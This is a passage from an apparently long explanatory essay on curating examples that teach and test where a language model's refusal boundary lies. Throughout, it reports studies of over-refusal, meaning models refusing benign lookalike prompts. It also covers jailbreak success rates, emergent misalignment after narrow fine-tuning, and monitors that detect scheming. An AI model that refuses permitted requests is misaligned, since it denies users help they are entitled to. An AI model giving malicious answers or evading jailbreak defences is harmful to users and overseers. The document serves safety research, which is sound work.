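The most blatant request eliminates nothing, because it would also be refused under every rival rule. A greedy curator could start with the worried-partner prompt, which eliminates three rivals, and then add the family prompt, which eliminates two more. Either prompt about a car then eliminates the last rival, but the calm request about a colleague is the better choice because it also provides a second check on the keyword and tone rules. At least three prompts are needed, because only the worried-partner prompt eliminates the purpose rule, only the family prompt eliminates the rule about other people, and neither eliminates the phones-only rule.

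A model can also combine the intended rule with a shortcut. Suppose it refuses secret tracking and also every prompt that contains "track". This rule fits all three labels, and no harmful prompt can eliminate it, because it refuses everything the intended rule refuses. The curator needs a benign prompt with the same word, such as the one about a hidden tracker. Likewise, only the furious phone owner's prompt eliminates a rule that refuses secret tracking and all angry prompts. Five examples, two refused and three answered, are then enough to eliminate all eight rival rules.

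The same reasoning applies to other topics. For each harmless cue that often accompanies harmful requests, the curator needs a benign prompt that contains it, and for each reassuring cue, such as a caring reason for asking, a harmful prompt that contains it.

A longer list of rival rules would probably require more examples. Curators also have to hold back some prompts until the developers decide on a policy. For example, under the intended rule as stated, the model would refuse to help a parent track a young child's phone, and the developers may not want that.

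### Hard harmful prompts need hard benign ones

For monotone rules, the mildest harmful cases and the riskiest benign ones form the smallest teaching set. Curators can rarely rank prompts by how harmful they are, but they can measure how often a model gets each one wrong. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct to each of 5,000 harmful prompts disguised by role play and similar framings. Three classifiers decided by majority vote whether each response was harmful. For 2,388 of the prompts, some but not all of the 64 responses were harmful.

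Gupta and colleagues ranked these 2,388 prompts by failure rate and trained the model to refuse either the hardest half or a random half. In some runs, they alternated the refusals with an equal number of benign prompts that look like jailbreaks.

| Training data | Attacks that succeed | Benign lookalikes refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
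| random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| hardest half and benign lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| random half and benign lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Without benign examples, the choice of harmful prompts made little difference, and both models refused most of the lookalikes. With benign examples, choosing the hardest half of the harmful prompts reduced successful attacks from 7.9% to 5.1% but raised refusals of lookalikes from 30% to 49%. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The hardest prompts may therefore have broadened what the models refused more than they improved the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from lookalikes.

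Gupta and colleagues tested only half of the theory's advice, because they selected the harmful prompts by difficulty but not the benign ones. A fuller test would also use the benign prompts that the model refuses most often. Difficult harmful prompts are not necessarily mild, since a disguised request can be hard for the model and still be extremely dangerous.

### Boundary pairs in one political topic

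López-Ávila and colleagues tested both refusal data and boundary pairs on political persuasion. Training Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals raised its refusal rate on harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also lowered the model's average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%, although all the training prompts were political. But the model's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent gain in general safety may have come from refusing almost anything that looked suspicious.

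To make boundary pairs, a generator turned each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a benign prompt on the same subject. One published pair concerns the Australian Border Force and refugee policy in 2020. The benign prompt is a question about the agency's role, and the harmful one is an instruction to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation.

The researchers added 4,986 benign prompts from such pairs to a set of refusals, and tested the model on 1,539 held-out pairs. Needless refusals of the benign prompts fell from 32.94% (about 507 prompts) to 4.16% (about 64). Refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, so the number of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse rose from about 125 to 189. The model thus made about seven fewer needless refusals for each additional harmful prompt it failed to refuse. Whether that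 is a good exchange depends on how harmful the answers are and how often real users send each kind of prompt.

The improvement also appeared in a second model, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In a later comparison, a verified set of benign pair prompts cut this model's over-refusal on the held-out pairs from 82.0% to 28.7%, while its refusal of the harmful prompts fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. Retraining Qwen with a different random seed changed its over-refusal on the pairs by at most 6.5 percentage points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain an improvement of nearly 29 points.

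López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets are not perfectly matched, so the results do not isolate which property of the data caused each change. The held-out pairs also come from the same kind of generator as the training pairs, and the researchers did not complete a check for near-duplicates. Both example pairs in the paper contrast a benign question with a harmful command. If most of the pairs follow this pattern, a model could do well by answering questions and refusing commands. Curators can prevent this by including benign commands, such as "Summarise the agency's role", and harmful questions.

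Benign prompts also need suitable responses. When the researchers replaced answers from an outside dataset with verified answers that Qwen had written to nearly the same prompts, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe responses rose modestly.

### The prompts that a pipeline throws away

Curators can lose well-chosen prompts while preparing the data. López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own refusals by adding an instruction to refuse, and kept a response only if a classifier recognised it as a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88% of the pool) did not produce a recognised refusal.

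Dropping the harmful prompts that a model answers even when told to refuse could remove some of the most useful examples, because the model's current boundary probably puts them on the wrong side. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 failures, or 0.20%. Another method attached a general refusal, written for a different prompt, to each failed prompt. Each of these methods keeps difficult prompts in the training set, though López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim that any of them leads to the best final model.

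### Covering separate regions

Boundary pairs helped only with the kind of request they covered. In the later comparison, adding them reduced Qwen's over-refusal on political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left its over-refusal on XSTest at 13.2%. Examples that locate the boundary for political persuasion evidently do little to show a model where it lies for violent language in video games. To reduce that second kind of over-refusal, the researchers built a separate set of 11,955 benign prompts with alarming words, in 18 types similar to those of XSTest.

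*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, uses the example of teaching a network to recognise forks to show where a training set may lack examples. If the training images show forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls between the known cases, but a fork with six falls beyond them and the network is more likely to get it wrong. A curator choosing examples about location tracking might cover phones and cars but leave out photographs that reveal where someone lives.

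The post also recommends varying features that should not affect the verdict, and prompt length is one such feature. López-Ávila and colleagues compared a training set with a controlled mix of prompt lengths to one where the generator determined the lengths. The model trained on controlled lengths refused more harmful political prompts in every length band, and the difference was largest for prompts of two to eight words. The two sets also differed in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

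Each separate region needs its own examples, so a policy with twelve topics like location tracking would need 60 at five per topic. López-Ávila and colleagues used nearly 5,000 benign pair prompts for one topic, but did not test how few would have worked. The difference between five and nearly 5,000 is partly because ordinary fine-tuning, unlike an ideal learner, does not discard a rival rule after one contrary example.

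### Prompts near the model's own boundary

A model's activations can help curators find benign prompts that it wrongly refuses. RASS, a method that Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) present in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, works as follows:

1. Generate toxic prompts, and have a model rewrite each into several harmless prompts that still sound suspicious.
2. Collect harmless prompts that several models refuse.
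3. Calculate the direction in the target model's activations from the average toxic prompt to the average wrongly refused one.
4. Rank each harmless rewrite by how closely its shift away from the toxic original follows that direction, and keep the highest-ranked ones.

RASS was better at finding failures in some models than in others. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the unselected English prompts but 61% of those that RASS selected. For the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the refusal rate rose only from 1.3% to 2.4%.

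The selected prompts had much smaller effects when used as training data. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. On the 1,000-prompt version of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, Llama 2's refusals fell from 76.5% to 75.1% with randomly chosen prompts and to 73.8% with prompts chosen by RASS. Qwen2.5's fell from 52.3% to 50.8% with random prompts and to 49.5% with RASS prompts. RASS roughly doubled the improvement, but both models still refused about as many benign prompts as before. This comparison did not measure how the models responded to harmful prompts.

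RASS can also miss prompts that the model confidently misclassifies. The model's own boundary can be far from the intended one, and such prompts may not lie near either cluster of activations that RASS uses. Curators still need a list of rival rules to find them.

### Separating the two kinds of prompt before training

Contrastive refinement uses similar prompts differently. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that over-refusal arises because harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes push a model's weights in similar directions, so training the model to refuse one kind makes it more likely to refuse the other. They found that the similarity between the two kinds of prompt stayed high throughout ordinary safety training.

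The method adds a stage before safety training that uses 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 toxic prompts. This stage moves the activations of the two groups apart in a middle layer while the later layers stay fixed. The model then gets ordinary safety training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals.

The table shows the share of OR-Bench's benign prompts that each model answered, followed by the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe.

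| Model | Ordinary safety training | With XSTest prompts added as examples | With contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

The same 250 benign prompts were therefore more useful in the contrastive stage than as ordinary training examples, although that stage also used 500 additional toxic prompts. OR-Bench is a fairer test here than XSTest, whose prompts the models had seen in training. General ability declined somewhat. Llama 3's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%.

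Lu and colleagues changed how the model learns as well as the examples it learns from. This can be worthwhile when a model treats two prompts as so similar that training on a label for one also affects how it handles the other. The curator still has to choose the pairs of prompts, and the method can separate only the kinds of prompt those pairs represent.

### Expert labels where classifiers are unsure

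Content moderation provides evidence that a few hundred carefully selected labels can be worth more than many cheap ones. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google Ads selects examples for classifiers of unsafe advertisements:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads, for instance as clickbait or benign.
2. The system groups similar ads within each label and looks for groups that overlap across labels.
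3. In those overlaps, it finds the closest pairs of ads with opposite labels. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. Experts label the pairs. The system uses some of these labels to train the model and the rest to test it.
5. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The pairs resemble boundary pairs, but they come from real ads instead of a generator. Krause and Chang compared this process with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They measured agreement with experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

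| Model and task | Crowdsourced labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The process used about 450 expert-labelled examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The larger model improved considerably and the smaller one did as well as before with far less data, but neither came close to the experts.

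Selection was only one of the changes. The expert labels were more accurate than the crowdsourced ones, and about 40% of the selected ads were violations, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced set. Krause and Chang did not report a run with expert labels on randomly chosen ads, which would separate these effects. Their models also only classified ads, whereas an assistant has to write an answer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, generated images from a written safety policy and kept those on which three model raters disagreed with each other, or agreed with each other but not with the target model. For each new image, they added the four most similar labelled examples to the target model's prompt. The written policy alone reduced the share of unsafe images the target model missed from 87.5% to 41.3%. Adding examples from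 a pool of 50 selected images reduced it to 24.5%, compared with 29.7% for a pool of 350 ordinary ones.

These results are weak evidence about over-refusal, because only 46 of the 918 test images were safe. The gain also depended on which models selected the examples. With an older set of models, the selected examples reduced misses only from 41.3% to 40.5%.

Disagreement is also a limited guide because raters can share mistakes. The three raters were separate calls to one model, so they probably shared many. If every model in a committee follows the same wrong rule, they all agree, and the curator never sees the prompt that would expose it. Using models with different training and checking a random sample by hand would reduce this risk.

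### When boundary examples carry the wrong labels

One objection to this procedure is that reviewers most often mislabel prompts near the boundary. In the location-tracking set, if a reviewer labels the worried partner's request "answer", the purpose rule fits all five examples and the intended rule no longer does. The mislabeled example then supports the purpose rule, which it was meant to eliminate.

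A small teaching set has little protection against labeling errors. A majority vote among several reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent, but the reviewers may share the same misunderstanding of examples near the boundary.

The evidence partly supports the objection. Krause and Chang found that crowdsourced labels for the selected ads agreed only moderately with expert labels (kappa was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one). In their experience, selected examples reliably beat crowdsourced data only when label quality exceeds 0.8. Liu and colleagues had two experts, who didn't know how the images had been chosen, label them. The experts disagreed on 24% of the selected images and 17% of the others, but with 100 images in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

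Removing ambiguous examples could remove the ones that show where a refusal boundary lies. It can help an ordinary classifier when the goal is a low average error. In one demonstration in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025), dropping the most ambiguous 20% of a noisy training set reduced test error by 14.9%.

Difficult examples can be correctly labelled, though. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), some examples made models worse when training moved from easy examples to difficult ones. Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% did not repair the damage, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause. Curators should therefore check difficult examples before dropping or relabelling them, and check whether the model can learn from them. Krause and Chang's smaller model, for example, may have been unable to use distinctions that helped their larger one.

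A classifier's errors on training prompts can help curators find labels to check. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) had a safety classifier judge each training prompt four times. The classifier was right all four times on 85% of prompts, and the paper treats prompts it judged correctly two or three times as close to the boundary. Further training on these borderline prompts brought gains that the paper calls "marginal but meaningful". A prompt that the classifier gets wrong every time needs a human check, since either the label is wrong or the classifier has learned a different rule from the intended one.

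*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) instead tracks how a model's confidence changes during training. Early on, the model fits both mislabelled images and difficult but correctly labelled ones poorly. The trend in its confidence helps to tell them apart.

The best way to protect a small refusal dataset is to put more effort into each label. At least two experts can label every selected prompt, and the curator can use two or three differently worded prompts to rule out each rival boundary. If the experts still disagree after discussing a prompt, the curator should send it to the people who write the policy instead of adding it to the training set. The curator can also include some clearer cases. López-Ávila and colleagues made 40% of the harmful prompts in their pairs clear, 40% borderline and the rest a mixture.

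### Deciding when to stop

The simplest rule is to stop adding examples once they have eliminated every rival on the list, but this works only if the list is complete. Krause and Chang use a practical test that needs no list, stopping when the model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. All their models stopped improving before reaching that level, after five or six rounds. Once a model plateaus, more examples of the same kind no longer help it, but its boundary may still be wrong.

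A curator can combine these ideas in a rule for each region of the policy:

- At least two examples eliminate every listed rival.
- On new boundary pairs, the rates of over-refusal and harmful answers are both below limits chosen in advance.
- A further round of red-teaming and model disagreement reveals no new rival.

The second condition requires a large enough test. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independently chosen benign prompts, the curator can be 95% confident that its over-refusal rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%. Testing harmful prompts to the same standard takes another 300. A set of 1,539 pairs, like that of López-Ávila and colleagues, is large enough to measure an over-refusal rate of about 4% to within one percentage point.

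Curators also have to keep the test prompts out of training and selection. Once a curator has used a failed test prompt to choose new examples, the next round needs new test prompts. Testing a well-specified boundary can therefore take many more labels than teaching it.

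## What remains undetermined after training on the examples

Even carefully chosen examples can leave a refusal boundary unsettled. The model may learn a different boundary that fits the same examples, or the intended boundary may lie outside the class of boundaries the curator assumed. Reviewers may disagree about the correct labels. For some requests, neither "refuse" nor "answer" may be the right verdict. More examples can rule out a competing boundary, but they can't settle a policy dispute or add a verdict that the labels don't include.

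### Narrow examples with broad effects

Suppose developers want a model to stop refusing questions about one topic. Examples from that topic are consistent with a boundary that changes only there, but also with answering every question. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested how far such a change spreads by training Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to be less likely to refuse prompts they had previously refused. Training on 620 cybersecurity prompts lowered Mistral's refusal rate from 67% to 6% in cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% on general safety prompts.

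Training a model to stop refusing general safety prompts had wider effects, as the table of refusal rates shows. In the last column, the training data also included ordinary Alpaca examples and refusals from the other topics.

| Model and topic | Originally | Safety refusals trained away | With examples from other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, safety | 94% | 37% | 41% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 70% |
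| Mistral, bias | 97% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen, safety | 98% | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93% | 13% | 55% |
| Qwen, bias | 100% | 62% | 70% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a loss of overall ability does not explain the fall in refusals. The added examples fully restored Mistral's refusals in cybersecurity but left large gaps elsewhere. Mushtaq and colleagues also found that topics whose activations resembled the target topic's before training tended to change more. This is weak evidence because there were only two target topics, but it suggests that a curator might add examples for those similar topics first.

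Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from a loss of refusals and says its cause is still contested. The paper also cites evidence that scores for identical answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

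Earlier safety training seems to make little difference. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers as the safety-trained version did.

The broad change may be easier to learn than the narrow one, according to work reviewed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). If so, a learner would tend towards a boundary that the curator never intended. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to avoid this tendency by varying the learning schedule on a single narrow dataset. They found no strong run that both fitted the training data equally well and behaved better on other questions. The models' activations on those questions before fine-tuning also predicted how well aligned the answers would be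 afterwards. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the model's starting state, although other training methods might find a narrower solution.

More varied data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports on guard models, which check conversations for unsafe behaviour. Adding more diverse training sets consistently improved their detection of scheming, but barely helped, or even hurt, their detection of some other kinds of failure that were missing from the training data.

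### Disagreement between models trained on the same data

Developers can look for undetermined labels by training several models on the same examples and comparing how they classify new prompts. If two models fit every example but classify a new prompt differently, the examples do not determine its label.

The simplest way to get different models is to change the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews evidence that models differing only in a training seed reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual cases and generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs. In another study it cites, models from one pretraining run differed only in the last data they were trained on. They refused alike after supervised fine-tuning but differently after identical post-training,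 so a comparison at one stage can miss differences that appear later.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained in the same way can share a mistake. A better comparison uses one model that refuses by default and one that answers by default. If prompt 600 is labelled "answer" and prompt 750 is labelled "refuse", the first model refuses everything from 601 upwards and the second refuses everything from 750 upwards. They disagree on the 149 prompts in between, which are exactly the ones the examples leave open. This works for any class in which the examples allow a strictest and a most permissive boundary, including the monotone rules. Developers could try to approximate it in a language model by rewarding one copy for refusing unlabelled prompts and another for answering them, as long as both still fit the labelled ones.

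### A complete teaching set for the wrong class

A teaching set can give a curator false assurance if they have misjudged the class. Suppose the curator assumes a single cut-off on the severity scale and labels prompt 699 "answer" and prompt 700 "refuse". But prompts 851 to 860 are questions about historical chemical attacks. They rank as severe because of their subject, but the developers want the model to answer them.

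The labels on prompts 699 and 700 are both correct, and only one cut-off fits them, so any consistent learner that uses a single cut-off will wrongly refuse the ten history questions. Retesting the model on those two prompts will not reveal the mistake. Comparing it with other models that use a single cut-off will not reveal it either, because they all learn the same one.

One "answer" label on a history question would expose the error, because no single cut-off fits all three labels. An empty version space is a clear sign that the assumed class or a label is wrong. Curators can check for this by labelling some prompts whose verdicts the assumed class already implies. In this example, 300 randomly drawn prompts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten history questions, or a 26% chance if there were only one such question.

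The curator could then assume a cut-off with one exception above it. Specifying that boundary takes six examples, one on each side of the cut-off and one on each side of each end of the exception. If there were a second exception, those six would likewise fail to specify the boundary.

A wrong assumption about the training algorithm can be just as misleading. György and colleagues prove that at most 2d + 2 examples (22 for ten features) can teach any linear rule on d yes/no features to a maximum-margin learner such as an SVM. They expect a multilayer neural network to perform very poorly with the same data. Even for a linear rule, ordinary gradient descent approached the maximum-margin boundary very slowly in their simulations. A model can therefore fit every example long before it reaches the boundary the curator calculated.

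### Reviewers who disagree about the label

So far we have assumed that each prompt has one correct label, but reviewers often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: reviewers misunderstand the task, the policy allows several readings, or people hold different values. Better instructions can reduce misunderstandings, and clearer policy wording can rule out some readings. When values conflict, someone has to decide whose view should count. Vague wording and conflicting values are hard to separate because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

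Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the responses. The researchers then studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. They fitted a short list of rules that reproduced each person's ratings, and compared it with the rules behind the experts' labels.

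Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply, and called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly settle these cases.

Groups of raters also disagreed with each other. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules for replies that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn these objections.

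Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. The rules can only give reasons to call a reply unsafe, so adding a group could make the boundary stricter but never more permissive. Applied to refusals, this would increase over-refusal and ignore people who think the majority is already too strict.

Disagreement varies widely by topic. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared labels of users' intent in HarmBench conversations. Three human raters did not all agree on 30% of conversations about non-violent crime, but only 4% of those about harassment. For three language models working from the same written definitions, the figures were 8% and 4%.

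Models can label examples consistently and still be wrong. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, language models agreed with one another more than people did, and the human raters' demographics affected their labels. The models' higher agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among people was by far the best predictor of where models' labels would differ from people's. Models are therefore least dependable as replacements for human reviewers on the prompts people disagree about most.

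In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves. The boundary that the examples specify may therefore also depend on whether reviewers are asked "Would this harm you?" or "Would this harm anyone?"

### What "unambiguous" can mean for a vague boundary

If reasonable people disagree about where a refusal boundary lies, a curator can still choose examples that settle every prompt on which all acceptable readings of the policy agree, and leave the rest open.

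Suppose reviewers accept any cut-off on the severity scale from prompt 651 to prompt 750. The curator labels prompt 650 "answer" and prompt 750 "refuse". The version space still contains 100 boundaries, all acceptable, so the specification is complete in this weaker sense. But two versions of a model may treat the same request differently. Developers who want consistent treatment have to choose one cut-off, even if they can't show that it is better than its neighbours.

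Developers could instead define the correct label as the majority verdict of a panel. This makes the label reproducible only if the panel is large or reviewers largely agree. If 55% of reviewers would refuse a prompt, a randomly chosen panel of three returns "refuse" 57% of the time. A panel of 123, as in DICES, does so about 87% of the time, but 45% of reviewers would still disagree with that label.

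### Requests that need a partial answer

Some requests fit neither label well because a general answer would be safe and a detailed one would not. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a binary boundary suits such dual-use requests badly, especially in biology and cybersecurity. In their example, OpenAI's o3 received two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious.

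Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. It has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example responses of three kinds: a direct answer, a safe-completion that stays at a general level, or a refusal with a reason and a constructive alternative. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards each response by

reward = helpfulness × safety,

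with both scores between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative.

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1, and general guidance with scores of 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to give general guidance. But the formula can also reward a mild violation more than safe guidance, since a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 would get 0.8.

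Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one of which was trained for safe completion. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other version's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

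Human reviewers compared the same two versions on 2,000 prompts, most of which produced no large difference in safety. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses and 87% of the refusal-trained responses as safe. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

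Adding a third verdict requires only slightly more examples if the class is simple. Suppose a model should answer prompts up to 599 on the severity scale, give partial answers from 600 to 799 and refuse the rest. Four examples specify the two cut-offs, but not what a partial answer may contain. To specify the contents, the curator has to label responses as well as prompts, and one prompt can have many acceptable and unacceptable responses.

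### Testing with a teaching set

A teaching set can also serve as a test. The curator gives the model the prompts without their labels and checks its verdicts. If the model's boundary belongs to the assumed class and every verdict is correct, that boundary must be the intended one. A test can establish this only if every other boundary in the class misclassifies at least one prompt, which is also the condition for a teaching set. The smallest such test is therefore the same size as the smallest teaching set.

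Default preferences reduce the number of examples needed to teach a rule, but not the number needed to test whether a model follows it. If a model can refuse at most one of 1,000 prompts, a learner that answers by default needs no examples to adopt "refuse nothing", but certifying that an unknown model refuses nothing still takes all 1,000 prompts. Similarly, two examples taught an SVM to refuse any prompt with at least two of three risk features, but certifying that a model follows this rule rather than any other linear threshold rule takes six.

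Brown, Schneider and colleagues study this kind of test for agents that choose actions in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020). They compare it to a driving test that a person could give to any agent. An agent passes exactly when every policy that is best by its own reward is also best by the person's. Brown and colleagues assume that the agent acts optimally for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and that the person's reward uses the same features.

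Under these assumptions, a choice between two courses of action limits the agent's possible weights, much as a labelled prompt limits a linear refusal rule. In a small simulated world with an island, two questions are enough. One checks that the agent would rather reach its goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water. In a driving simulation, one test was perfectly accurate using only six of 100 preferences from a simulated person. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

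Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments with two questions. The tester must be able to design both test environments and read the agent's entire optimal policy in each, so each question gives far more information than a single refusal.

If the tester sees only individual actions, exact certification is impossible, partly because the agent may act differently when asked again. Language models also vary in this way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a finding that random sampling changed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts on average. If a model answers a harmful prompt 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it answer at least once.

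### Random tests and deliberate attackers

Random testing doesn't require a list of rival boundaries. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 random prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts from the same source is below about 1%. With 3,000 prompts and no mistakes, that limit falls to about 0.1%. A rate just under 0.1% would still produce almost 1,000 failures in every million prompts.

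If the failure rate is 0.1%, an attacker who also sends 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Most attackers search more efficiently, by trying unusual languages, disguises and small changes to earlier attempts. The test may contain almost no prompts like these, in which case it puts no useful limit on how often they succeed.

A teaching set gives stronger protection if the class is right. If a model has a single cut-off, correct verdicts on prompts 699 and 700 guarantee correct verdicts on all 1,000 prompts, including any an attacker might choose. Random tests can help check whether the class is right, as with the history questions, but they often miss rare exceptions.

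### Testing requirements instead of single prompts

A refusal policy contains many requirements, and a model that meets the tested ones may fail others. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes Aligned-PAC, a framework that samples requirements as well as examples. Each requirement, or proxy, has a loss function ℓ, a distribution of inputs D and a threshold τ for acceptable average loss. For example, one proxy might cap refusals of ordinary questions about medicines at 5%, and another might cap answers to disguised requests for weapons at 0.1%.

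If T is the population of proxies, the goal is to minimise

P(average loss on D > τ), for a proxy (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

This is the probability that the model violates a randomly drawn requirement. The model gets no credit for doing better than a threshold requires, so an excellent record on medicines cannot make up for failures on weapons.

To check a finished model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua draw n new requirements and test each on k new prompts. They accept the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold every time. Rounded up, the numbers are

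n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k = ln 2 / (2γ²).

If the model violates more than a fraction ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ, it passes the test with probability at most δ. For ε = 1%, δ = 5% and γ = five percentage points, the test uses 600 requirements with 139 prompts each, or 83,400 prompts. The prompts for each requirement need only a 50% chance of detecting a violation, because a model that violates more than 1% of all requirements will probably violate several of the 600 tested.

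A margin of five points is far too wide for requests about weapons. If the test instead allows no failures on any requirement, an even chance of detecting a failure rate of 0.1% takes 693 prompts per requirement, or about 416,000 prompts for 600 requirements.

A model may do worse on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training, and measuring this gap to the same precision takes more requirements. The number needed to estimate the gap to within ε grows as 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. They measure the gap by the squared size of the violations, and their simplest method takes 3,506 new requirements to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

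The number of requirements a learner must see during training to do well on new ones remains an open question. If one boundary in a finite class meets every requirement and the learner can measure each loss exactly, the PAC bound for finite classes applies, with requirements in place of random examples. No comparable formula is known for language models.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method for meeting the requirements used in training. It repeatedly trains a model and gives more weight to the requirements that the model violates. The proof assumes that some model meets every requirement by a margin, and that each round of training comes close to the best weighted average. The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each use. Its average loss meets every training requirement, but an individual model's loss may not.

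All these guarantees depend on how developers choose the population of requirements. If 600 requirements are mostly variations on weapons and fraud, a model that passes them may still handle self-harm requests badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but the agent might miss the same cases as the model under test.

### The cost of agreeing on a boundary

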